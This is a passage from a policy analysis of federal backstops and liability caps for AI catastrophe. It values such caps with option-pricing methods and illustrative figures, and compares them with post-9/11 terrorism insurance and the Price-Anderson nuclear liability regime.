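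Trout and colleagues fear a similar chain of events after an AI catastrophe. They estimate that September 11 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Deaths and property damage accounted for $56 billion of that, and lost economic output for most of the rest. Insurance exclusions might be broader after an AI catastrophe. The terrorism exclusions mattered most to large companies and likely targets, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so a failure at one of them might lead insurers to exclude AI from policies across the whole economy.

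But the economy managed without a federal backstop for more than a year after the attacks, and did better than the industry had predicted. Woodall reported in June 2002 that banks were still lending to customers without terrorism cover, though they charged some of them higher fees. Reinsurers had raised about $25 billion in new capital, attracted by rising prices. However, Congress's Joint Economic Committee had found in May that the insurance problem posed a significant threat to growth. Terrorism cover had largely disappeared by the time Congress created the federal program later that year, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004).

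It is also unclear how much of the damage a backstop could have prevented. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the loss to consumers changing their behavior out of fear, and do not say how much came from the lack of insurance. Reinsurance for the airlines' insurers would not have made people less afraid to fly.

Insurers have begun withdrawing some AI cover before any catastrophe. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS. This leaves businesses exposed now, but they would lose less cover if insurers withdrew suddenly after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers begin excluding AI catastrophes they currently cover by accident, so that everyone else can prepare. The remaining risk of a sudden withdrawal is a reason for the government to back the insurers of AI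 users, which it could do without relieving the developer whose model failed.

### Whether an unused backstop is free

A backstop could cost the government money even if private insurers managed on their own, contrary to the CSIS argument. A healthy insurance market makes the government less likely to have to pay for moderate losses, but it doesn't prevent a $100 billion disaster, of which the government would have to cover $79.5 billion under the CSIS plan.

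Suppose such a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The government would have a 99 percent chance of getting through a decade without paying anything. Its promise would still have an expected cost of about $80 million a year, before any recovery from the developer, and a private insurer would charge more than that for the same coverage. Congress would learn almost nothing from ten years without a disaster about whether it had charged too little for the promise.

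Guarantees also change prices as soon as they take effect. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she wanted the government to backstop the company's data center loans, which would make them cheaper (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). She quickly walked the remark back, but her reasoning was sound. A lender that can't lose its money will accept a lower interest rate, even if the borrower ends up repaying every dollar. A liability cap makes capital cheaper in much the same way.

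A backstop without a cap would help the developer less directly. If the government could still collect everything the developer had, the developer's shareholders would face the same loss as before. But a hospital that could insure itself against a failure of its AI agents might buy more of them from the developer. This could be good for everyone if the agents were safe enough. The government's promise would still have increased the use of AI agents, even if the government never paid a claim.

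## What a liability cap is worth to a developer

The value of a liability cap depends mostly on how much the developer could have paid without one. Using plausible but invented odds, a $15 billion cap is worth $90 million a year to a company with $30 billion and $1.57 billion a year to a company with $1 trillion. Economists calculate such values by treating the protection as an option, a method they first used for shares and then extended to government guarantees of bank deposits.

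### Why a guarantee is a put option

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If you own a share worth $100 and have the right to sell it for $90 at any time in the next year, you can't lose more than $10, however far the price falls. That right is worth more on a volatile share than on a steady one, because a steady share will probably never fall below $90.

A guarantee of bank deposits gives a bank's owners much the same right. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and owes its depositors $95 million. If the loans go bad, the owners can in effect hand them to the government, which pays the depositors in full.

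Now suppose the owners can choose between two sets of loans. The safe ones will still be worth $100 million next year. The risky ones are equally likely to be worth $110 million or $90 million. Ignoring interest, the owners keep $5 million with the safe loans. With the risky ones, they keep $15 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $7.5 million on average. Both sets of loans are worth $100 million on average, so the owners' extra $2.5 million comes from the government, which has to pay depositors $5 million half the time. Without the guarantee, depositors who understood the risk would have demanded more interest, which would have used up the owners' gain.

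The economist Robert Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, gave a formula for what such a guarantee costs. For each dollar of debt guaranteed, the cost g is

g = N(h2) − (1/d) × N(h1)

where h1 = (ln d − t/2) / √t, and h2 = h1 + √t.

Here d is the debt, discounted to today at a riskless interest rate, divided by the value of the bank's assets. The variance t measures how much the value of those assets is likely to change before the guarantee ends, and for a one-year guarantee it is the yearly volatility squared. N(x) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x. N(h2) is roughly the chance that the bank fails, and the rest of the formula subtracts what the guarantor recovers from the failed bank's assets.

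If the same bank, for which d is 0.95, has assets with a volatility of 5 percent a year, then t is 0.0025, h1 is about −1.05 and h2 is about −1.00. The guarantor can expect to pay 15.8 cents per dollar of deposits and recover 15.4 cents, so the guarantee costs about 0.4 cents. If the bank doubles its volatility to 10 percent, the guarantor can expect to pay 32.2 cents and recover 30.2 cents, and the cost rises to about 2 cents. For a bank with $95 billion of deposits, the cost would rise from about $390 million to about $1.9 billion. Unless somebody charges the owners for that extra $1.5 billion of protection, they get it for free by taking more risk.

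Merton started from the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option from an asset's value and volatility, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*. That paper applies the same approach to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The approach is harder to apply to AI accidents because the formula assumes that asset values move in small steps, so that one number can describe the risk, whereas an AI disaster would cause a single large jump. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so anyone can measure their volatility, but their daily movements mostly reflect news about customers and competitors. Volatility measured in calm years could therefore leave out the risk of a disaster entirely.

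### From deposits to damages

Merton's idea still works without his formula. A developer's owners already have one put option, because limited liability lets them hand the company to its creditors and owe nothing more. A cap gives them another, the right to pass damages above a fixed amount to somebody else.

Defenders of a backstop can also use the comparison with banks. Uninsured depositors can charge a risky bank more interest, but most of the people an AI disaster would hurt have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it for the risk. The developer therefore gets the protection of limited liability for free, even if Congress does nothing.

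Let L be the damages the developer owes, K the cap, and V the most its owners could lose. As long as K is smaller than V, a cap gives the owners an average gain of

E[min(L, V) − min(L, K)]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and "min" means the smaller of two numbers. Without a cap, the owners pay the damages or lose the whole company, worth V, whichever costs them less. With a cap, they pay the damages or K, whichever is less. They would never have paid more than V, so public money that covers losses above V helps victims but not the owners.

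In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. A disaster has a 60 percent chance of doing $20 billion of damage, a 30 percent chance of doing $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of doing $2 trillion. Courts make the developer pay for as much of the damage as it can afford. Congress then caps the developer's liability at $15 billion, a little below the nuclear industry's limit, and has the government pay victims the rest.

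For a company worth $30 billion, the cap saves $5 billion in the smallest disaster. Without the cap, either of the larger disasters would wipe the company out, so the cap saves it $15 billion in each. The average saving is $9 billion per disaster, or $90 million a year. A company worth $1 trillion also saves $5 billion in the smallest disaster, but it saves $185 billion in the middle one and $985 billion in the largest. Its average saving is $157 billion per disaster, or $1.57 billion a year.

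| Yearly average | Company worth $30 billion | Company worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the company pays without a cap | $240 million | $1.72 billion |
| Damages the company pays with a $15 billion cap | $150 million | $150 million |
| Owners' gain from the cap | $90 million | $1.57 billion |
| Victims' gain from the public payment | $2.48 billion | $1 billion |
| Government's cost | $2.57 billion | $2.57 billion |

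The government's cost is the same for both companies, so it is a poor measure of the subsidy to the developer. About 4 percent of the money benefits the owners of the smaller company, and 61 percent benefits the owners of the larger one. The same law can therefore mainly help victims when the developer is a start-up and mainly help shareholders when it is a company like Google, so people's view of a backstop will depend on which kind of company they picture.

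### The effect on care and on the cost of capital

The cap also reduces what a company saves by preventing a disaster. For the smaller company, the average saving falls from $24 billion to $15 billion. For the larger company, it falls from $172 billion to $15 billion. The average disaster does $272 billion of damage, so even the trillion-dollar company has too little reason to prevent one without the cap, and the cap gives it far less.

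Suppose some precautions would halve the yearly chance of disaster. Based on expected damages alone, the larger company should be willing to pay up to $860 million a year for them without a cap, but only $75 million with one. For the smaller company, the cap lowers that limit from $120 million to $75 million.

The cap does even more to weaken the incentive for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the larger company could build a switch that stopped all its agents at once, reducing the damage from a disaster from $200 billion to $20 billion. The switch would save the company $180 billion in that disaster if there were no cap, but nothing under the cap, because the company would owe $15 billion either way.

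On these numbers, a cap would make capital only slightly cheaper, an effect critics also raise. The larger company gains about 0.16 percent of its value each year, so investors who would have wanted a 10 percent return should accept about 9.84 percent. The smaller company gains 0.3 percent, which would lower the return to 9.7 percent. Investors in AI companies surely can't predict their returns that precisely. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) cites reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company would take in $1.57 billion in about nine days.

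A liability cap creates more danger by reducing safety spending than by bringing extra money into the industry, at least if developers weigh expected damages when they decide how careful to be.

All of this assumes that the victims win in court. If they had only a 1 in 5 chance of proving negligence, the cap would be worth a fifth as much, or $18 million a year to the smaller company and $314 million to the larger one. That matters for the trade some defenders want, in which developers accept strict liability in exchange for a cap. Before the trade, the smaller company would expect to pay $48 million a year and the larger one $344 million. After it, each would expect to pay $150 million. The smaller company would lose $102 million a year by the trade and have more reason to prevent a disaster. The larger one would gain $194 million a year and have less. (This treats the 1 in 5 chance as fixed,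 although a company could lower it by taking more care.)

### How much depends on the worst disasters

The value of the cap to a rich company depends heavily on the odds of a $2 trillion disaster, which nobody knows. The next table keeps the 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster and the $15 billion cap but changes how likely each size is.

| Odds of $20 billion / $200 billion / $2 trillion | Gain to $30 billion company | Gain to $1 trillion company | Government's cost |
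|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 9 / 1 | $60 million | $310 million | $410 million |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | $90 million | $1.57 billion | $2.57 billion |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | $120 million | $3.71 billion | $6.71 billion |

The smaller company's gain only doubles from the top row to the bottom, because either a $200 billion or a $2 trillion disaster would bankrupt it. The larger company's gain rises twelvefold and the government's cost sixteenfold. Calling the subsidy minor is reasonable for someone who expects AI accidents to resemble very bad data breaches, but not for someone who takes the possibility of an engineered pandemic seriously.

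If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, every dollar figure in the table falls by 90%. Trout finds little consensus among experts about AI catastrophes, so an error of that size would not be surprising.

Raising the cap reduces the subsidy, but by different amounts for different companies. A $30 billion cap would be worth nothing to the smaller company. A $200 billion cap would still be worth $800 million a year to the larger one, about half as much as the $15 billion cap, because it would save the company so much in a $2 trillion disaster. But it would give the company more reason to take care than the $15 billion cap would. Preventing the average disaster would save the larger company $92 billion under the $200 billion cap, compared with $15 billion under the $15 billion cap and $172 billion with no cap.

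### Which developers could pay

Developers' financial worth is easier to determine than their likelihood of causing a catastrophe, and it has changed a great deal since 2025. That year Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Besides its net assets, each had yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions.

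Trout thought smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue would probably go bankrupt. Most of their assets were algorithms, brand names and staff knowledge, which creditors would find hard to sell. The staff could also leave, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Anthropic, valued at about $60 billion, was also in this group, though he thought it the most likely of them to raise more money in an emergency. He could not tell whether OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, would find the money. He thought Elon Musk's xAI was in a stronger position than its revenue suggested, because it had a very rich backer and a supercomputer.

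Anthropic would now pass the test several times over. At the end of June 2026 it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams. Its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company rather than existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows the company selling about 97 percent of the shares on offer. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that makes roughly $210 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since June. Its market value when trading began was $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

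Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting rule. When the company's share value rose, the rule required it to revalue notes that investors had, in effect, already converted into shares. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

OpenAI would probably pass too. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $11 billion in November, at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. But it spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of only $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, and Deutscher puts its commitments for chips and data centers at more than $665 billion. A $20 billion judgment would hurt, but investors who value a company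 at over $1 trillion would normally rather pay it than lose the company.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, as CBS News notes. Whether victims could reach that money depends on how the business is organized. Limited liability generally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, so any large developer could make itself partly judgment-proof by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent responsible. The smallest start-ups probably still fail the test. Mistral was worth about $6 billion in 2025 and would need to have grown enormously to survive a $20 billion judgment.

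A $200 billion judgment would be much harder for Anthropic to pay. Its cash might just cover the amount, but Williams warns that the company could struggle to meet its existing commitments for computing power if its revenue grows more slowly. It would probably need to sell new shares just after its model had caused a disaster. According to EconoTimes, the company warns in its filing that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and bring regulatory costs.

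Market value therefore overstates what a developer could pay. Suppose a disaster cut the trillion-dollar company's value to $200 billion before any court ruled. The $15 billion cap would then be worth $770 million a year to its owners, about half the earlier figure.

Even so, the growth of these companies weakens the argument that bankruptcy already limits owners' losses as a cap would. If Congress had passed the $15 billion cap in 2025, it would have been worth, on the invented odds, about $210 million a year to the owners of a company valued at $60 billion, as Anthropic was then. The same cap would be worth about $2.07 billion a year, roughly ten times as much, to the owners of a company valued at $1.5 trillion.

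### Average cost and market price

The figures so far are averages, but a private investor would charge more than the average loss to take on the same risk because of when the losses would come.

Suppose someone offers you a fee to make one of two promises. Under the first, you have a 1 percent chance of having to pay $100 in an ordinary year. Under the second, the chance and the amount are the same, but you would only have to pay in a year when the stock market has halved and you may have lost your job. Both promises cost you $1 on average, but you would want a higher fee for the second. If $100 in that terrible year matters to you as much as $200 in an ordinary one, a fair fee for the second promise is $2.

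The budget cost of a government guarantee is the average payment, discounted at the government's borrowing rate. Its fair value is what private investors would charge for the same guarantee. The two are close when the risk is unrelated to the wider economy, such as an earthquake in a remote region, but they can be far apart when the risk arrives together with an economic crash.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI and points out that an accident large enough to trigger them would probably also send AI shares down sharply. Hurricanes rarely cause stocks to fall sharply, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. The article assumes that investors in AI bonds would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and estimates that they would want to be paid 10 to 14 percent, or five to seven times the average loss. Part of that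 markup compensates investors for the risk of losing money when AI shares are also falling, and part for not knowing whether the 2 percent figure is right.

The same markup would raise the value of the government's promise in the invented example from $2.57 billion a year to between $13 billion and $18 billion. The larger company's gain would rise from $1.57 billion to between $8 billion and $11 billion, or about 1 percent of its value each year, which would no longer be a trivial reduction in its cost of capital.

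There are good reasons to treat those figures as an upper range. The markup is an estimate for bonds that nobody had yet sold, and the proposed market was small. AI Frontiers assumed that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that cover could perhaps reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors who want 14 percent to cover the first $500 million might want much more, or much less, to cover a share of the next trillion. The fall in AI shares also makes each dollar the cap saves more valuable to the owners but leaves them with fewer dollars to save. If the disaster cut the company's value to $200 billion and the owners valued a dollar in the crash at $2, the cap would be worth $1.54 billion a year, almost the same as before either adjustment.

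People disagree about which measure a government should use. Supporters of budget cost point out that the Treasury, unlike private investors, can borrow through a slump and spread the bill over decades. Supporters of fair value reply that the money still comes from taxpayers, who would owe it after a disaster in which many of them had lost jobs and savings. The argument for fair value seems stronger for a catastrophe big enough to cause a recession, since spreading the bill over everyone doesn't help much when everyone is poorer.

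Fair value is the better measure for the narrower question of whether a cap subsidizes developers. Without the cap, the company's investors would bear the risk and would want the market price for doing so. A developer that paid only the average cost of the cap would still receive a subsidy.

Economists have used share prices, borrowing costs or decades of operating records to estimate what this kind of protection was worth to banks and nuclear operators. An estimate for AI has to start from guesses about how often disasters happen, how large they are and how much of the damage courts would make the developer pay. Catastrophe bonds could eventually replace some of the guesswork with prices. AI Frontiers suggests that even a failed sale would be informative, because investors who refused to buy at a plausible price might think the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But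 they might also refuse because they didn't understand the bonds, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which reason applied.

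## What the nuclear liability cap was worth and what it did to safety

The best-known estimates of the nuclear liability cap's value range from $600,000 to $33 million a year per reactor, and one of the economists who produced them has disowned his own estimate. There is even less evidence on whether the cap made reactors less safe. These questions should be easier to answer for nuclear power than for AI, because American reactors have operated under a cap since 1957 and engineers have spent decades estimating how often they might fail.

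### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Suppose an accident at one large reactor does $100 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, the most cover that private insurers sell. Every owner of a large reactor then pays up to $158 million for each one it has, wherever the accident happened. The country has 95 such reactors, so this second layer holds about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the industry's liability ends there. (An accident involving three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would have a limit of $47.8 billion.)

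That leaves nearly $84 billion of damage uncovered. The act provides special procedures for Congress to approve further compensation, but it names no source of money. Congress could charge taxpayers or the nuclear industry, or it could approve nothing. Recent AI proposals, including those from CSIS and from Trout and colleagues, treat the government as a third layer above the private ones, but for a large reactor that layer amounts to a promise that Congress will consider further compensation.

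Under the 1957 act, reactor owners had to buy $60 million of private insurance, according to *Nuclear Power* (Koplow, 2011), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Their liability stopped at $560 million, and the federal government covered the difference. Congress later replaced the federal money with payments from other reactor owners, and in 1988 it raised the limit to about $7 billion. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, discusses bringing back federal coverage.

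Reactors under 100 megawatts still have government indemnity. A plant with six small reactors of the kind NuScale has designed would need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay the next $486 million in claims. The AI proposals therefore look more like the original 1957 Price-Anderson Act, or the current rule for small reactors, than the current rule for large ones. In 2024 Congress extended the act to cover reactors licensed through 2065.

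In return for the cap, owners accept responsibility for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defenses. This is close to the trade that Trout wants for AI. Victims need these concessions because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. But collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years, since owners owe no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor.

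The $16.3 billion is what the entire nuclear industry would pay. A company with one reactor would owe at most about $166 million, or 1 percent, whether or not it caused the accident. If five AI developers shared a pool equally, the one at fault would pay 20 percent. A nuclear-style pool would therefore give an AI developer more reason to take care than it gives a reactor owner, provided the developer could pay. Even in the nuclear industry, it is uncertain whether owners could pay. Koplow cites a 2004 federal audit which found that stand-alone companies with limited liability owned nearly 30 percent of reactors. Their insurer requires parent companies to guarantee the payments, but no court had tested the guarantees.

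No accident has reached the second layer. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which produced the most claims, led to about $71 million in payments.

### Estimating the subsidy from insurance premiums

Nobody sells full insurance against a $100 billion nuclear accident, so economists can't look up the price. Some have tried to infer it from what insurers charge to cover smaller losses.

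Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started with the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely a worst-case accident is. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, a paper from 2000, set out a corrected version of the problem. With q as the damage in millions of dollars, the two starting points are

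average of min(q, 160) = 0.28

chance that q is at least 10,000 = 0.0000008

The first line means that the insurer expects to pay $280,000 a year for each reactor. The second means that a reactor has an 8 in 10 million chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage or more. The economists then assume that the chance of an accident doing more than q of damage follows the curve

1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln q))

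and choose a and b to fit both numbers as closely as they can. The curve gives odds for accidents of every size, including those no insurer will cover. The subsidy is the average yearly damage above the cap, plus an allowance for an insurer's overheads and profit.

By this method, Dubin and Rothwell valued the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes's Cato Institute article gives the second figure as up to $33 million in 2001 dollars. *Federal Energy Subsidies* (Andersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 1992), a report from the US energy department's statistical agency, gives it as $27.7 million and multiplies by 110 reactors to get $3 billion a year. Grist then reported roughly $30 million as the agency's own finding and concluded that the act had probably been worth more than $100 billion since it began. All three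 figures of about $30 million come from the same calculation, which contained a mistake.

In a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. They had assumed that the policy paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage, but it also paid the first $160 million of damage from any larger accident. Because the premium covered more than they thought, it implied that accidents were rarer. Correcting this reduced the subsidy estimates by a factor of four to ten, to $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

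Heyes doesn't trust the corrected figure either. In 2002 he wrote that he knew "squat about nuclear power," that the true subsidy might be ten times larger, and that he did not think his number was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the real odds of a catastrophe and has set the premium to match, and Heyes objects that no such person exists. Rothwell also thought the approach should be reexamined.

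The Canadian estimates in the 2000 paper show that the subsidy can't be estimated closely from the premium alone. Canada capped an operator's liability at C$75 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes kept the premium the same and varied the worst case, because experts disagreed about it. If the worst accident did $1 billion of damage and had a 1 in a million chance each year, the subsidy came to C$670,000 for each reactor. If it did $100 billion and had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the subsidy came to C$208 million, about 300 times as much. The expected damage from that $100 billion accident is only $1 million a year, so almost all of the larger estimate comes from the shape of the curve, which nobody can check against real accidents because there have been so few.

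The method also overstates the owners' gain, because it measures the cost of full insurance, which covers damages they would have escaped through bankruptcy even without the cap.

### The budget office's figure and Heyes's cents

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published in 2008, calculates the subsidy from the odds and damage of an accident instead of from premiums. The office took the odds from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and estimates of injuries and property damage from a simulated release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It concluded that an accident doing about $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years, and that the subsidy was about $600,000 a year for each reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of generating power at a new plant.

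Those numbers are inconsistent. Three chances in 100 million times $500 billion is $15,000 a year. To reach $600,000, the accident would have to happen 40 times as often, or about once in 830,000 years. The office may have misprinted one of the numbers or included smaller accidents without saying so. Its main conclusion holds either way, because it also calculated that a premium of $6 million a year would raise the cost of power by only 1 percent.

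The office warned that its estimate was not precise, and Koplow complains that it gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the assumptions. He has similar doubts about a French estimate of at most €3.3 million a year per reactor, which may leave out deliberate attacks and accidents involving stored fuel. Such estimates can include only the accidents engineers have thought of, and this limitation would be a much bigger problem for AI.

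Heyes's 2002 article contains a larger discrepancy. He wrote that his work with Liston-Heyes implied a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average reactor generated about 5.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1991, according to figures in Andersen and colleagues, so that subsidy would be worth $111 million to $167 million a year per reactor. His corrected American estimate of $2.3 million is about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. He may have been thinking of the Canadian results, which reach 2.8 and 3.6 cents, but only when the worst accident is assumed to do $100 billion of damage.

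The table puts the American estimates on one scale, using the 1991 output and ignoring inflation.

| Estimate | Per reactor per year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million | 0.4 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, correcting them | $2.3 million | 0.04 |
| Congressional Budget Office, as printed | $600,000 | 0.01 |
| The same office's damage and odds, multiplied | $15,000 | 0.0003 |
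| Koplow, preferred range | $5.6 million to $139 million | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| Heyes's personal view in 2002 | $28 million to $1.7 billion | 0.5 to 30 |

The first four rows are calculations, and all come to less than half a cent at a time when industrial customers paid around 5 cents. The last two are judgments about how wrong the calculations could be. Koplow says that Heyes put the subsidy at 0.5 to 2.5 cents, but Heyes's upper figure was 30 cents, so Koplow's own ceiling of 2.5 cents has little support. The smaller estimates seem more likely to be right about the cap's average cost, though none of them deserves much confidence.

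### Why the industry fought for the cap

Koplow questions the low estimates of the cap's value, given how long the industry has fought to keep it. A vice president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau station and would influence decisions about later ones. The credit agency Fitch called the 2005 extension of Price-Anderson "vital to encouraging further nuclear investment."

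One possible explanation for the gap is that averages leave out the risk of ruin. A utility's shareholders may not care about $600,000 a year, but they do care about a small chance of losing the company. Koplow suggests that the cap is valuable mainly because investors accept a lower return when it is in place. This probably explains only part of the gap. Even if investors wanted seven times the average loss, the top of the range in the AI bond proposal, the corrected estimate would rise only from $2.3 million to $16 million.

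Another answer is that in 1957 no insurer would have sold full cover at any price. The choice for a utility was then between building with a cap and not building, and the average cost of accidents hardly came into it. That would make the cap's effect on the activity level much larger than its dollar value suggests. (People who benefit from a cap also have every reason to say they couldn't manage without one.)

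The cap wasn't enough to keep the nuclear industry growing. Only two American reactors were under active construction in the early 1990s, and Andersen and colleagues note that tighter safety rules had raised building costs. In 2008 the budget office estimated that, even with the cap, power from a new reactor would cost about 30 percent more than power from coal or gas.

### Whether operators took less care

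Heyes wrote in 2002 that there was little or no hard evidence on whether liability caps made plants less safe. The most direct testimony he cited came from a mid-1990s court case in which a group that included the City of Toronto challenged Canada's cap. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the province's monopoly electricity supplier. He read the memo as showing that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation, knew what extra safety would cost and looked for alternatives to paying for it.

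Winter concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but under cross-examination he said he could not tell whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent. The challenge eventually failed.

The memo is decent evidence that managers weighed safety against money, which the moral hazard argument requires. But it does little to show that the cap changed their decisions, because a company with unlimited liability would also look for cheaper ways to be safe. In 1997 Ontario Hydro shut down seven of its 19 reactors after a report criticized their management and called safety only "minimally acceptable." That is consistent with the case against the cap, but Ontario Hydro was a monopoly, and monopolies can be badly run for many other reasons.

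*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) is a better-designed study, of reactor ownership. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The study compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. It found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Those reactors also generated more power.

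Her 2014 summary of the research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, argues that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding incidents. A plant owner in that market loses sales when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, whereas a regulated utility can often recover its costs from customers.

The size of the improvement is in doubt. Unsafe events are so rare that the estimates are noisy, as LSE (2014) acknowledged. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reports correcting errors in the data and methods of this research and finding a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Still, profit-seeking owners probably did no worse than regulated ones.

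Both groups of reactors had the same liability cap, so comparing them can't show what the cap did. If Hausman is right, the comparison does suggest that owners take more care when carelessness costs them money, as critics of a cap believe. But it also suggests that the prospect of their own losses can lead owners to protect the public, when the same precautions prevent both a costly shutdown and a catastrophe. The unsafe events she counted were emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and a meltdown might have different causes.

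### The owner's own losses

Even with a cap, a reactor owner can lose its own plant. Koplow found that the owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland carried about $6.5 billion of insurance for its own property and lost business, 14 times what one reactor there would have contributed to the public's compensation. About half of that insurance applied only to terrorist attacks, so for an ordinary accident the ratio was closer to seven. Koplow takes this as a sign that insurers would sell more liability cover if the law required it. It also shows how much an owner has at stake, although its insurers bear some of that risk.

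Suppose a company worth $20 billion owns one reactor, and an accident does $5 billion of damage to its business and $100 billion to the public. Without a cap, the company loses all $20 billion. Under Price-Anderson, it loses the $5 billion and pays $158 million into the pool, leaving aside the surcharge. The cap removes about three-quarters of the company's financial reason to prevent the accident, but avoiding a $5.2 billion loss is still a strong reason.

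Now suppose a better containment building would not save the reactor but would reduce the public's damage from $100 billion to $5 billion. Without a cap, the building would save the company about $10 billion in an accident. With the cap, it would save about $110 million, because the other reactor owners would still pay nearly all of the $5 billion. The owner's losses therefore encourage it to prevent meltdowns but do very little to make it protect the neighbors once a meltdown has begun.

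Even the first of these incentives may be weaker for an AI developer. A faulty agent could wreck hospitals and banks without damaging the developer's data centers. The company would lose customers and perhaps its reputation, but it would still have its chips and its model.

### Regulation and liability together

If the NRC dictated every safety decision, a liability cap could not reduce care, because owners could not choose to take less. Heyes observed that this would be much like having the commission run the plants itself. In practice, owners keep some discretion and can try to change the rules.

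Plant security shows how far a regulator can make up for weak liability. Before September 11, 2001, reactors failed about half of the mock attacks that the NRC staged, according to Koplow, even though the NRC's standard assumed only three attackers. The NRC later toughened the standard, and from 2004 to 2008 plants reportedly failed about 5 percent of the tests, though nobody outside verified the details. Security improved with the liability cap still in place, but only after the September 11 attacks on other targets. Koplow also cites a federal audit that found the industry had pressed the NRC to drop the kinds of attack that the industry thought too expensive to defend against.

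Congress has gone further for the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. The government pays all the damages they owe the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so they have nothing to fear from lawsuits. Instead, the department can fine them for safety violations, and employees and directors who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties. An AI backstop could work the same way, though it would need detailed safety rules and someone to enforce them.

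Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the cap from the effect of regulation, because American commercial reactors have always had both, and nuclear insurers inspect the plants as well. Congress raised the cap more than twelvefold in 1988, but for every large reactor at once, so no group of similar reactors kept the old cap for comparison. Safety rules were also changing in that period, after Three Mile Island. The industry's record since then is equally consistent with the cap having done no harm and with the cap having weakened owners' incentives while the NRC compensated.

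Critics of an AI backstop therefore can't point to a measured increase in nuclear accidents. But supporters who cite nuclear power as proof that a cap is harmless have a harder problem. Frontier developers have no regulator with anything like the NRC's authority over daily operations, and the nuclear record provides almost no evidence about the effects of a cap without one.

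## Flat-rate deposit insurance and the savings and loan crisis

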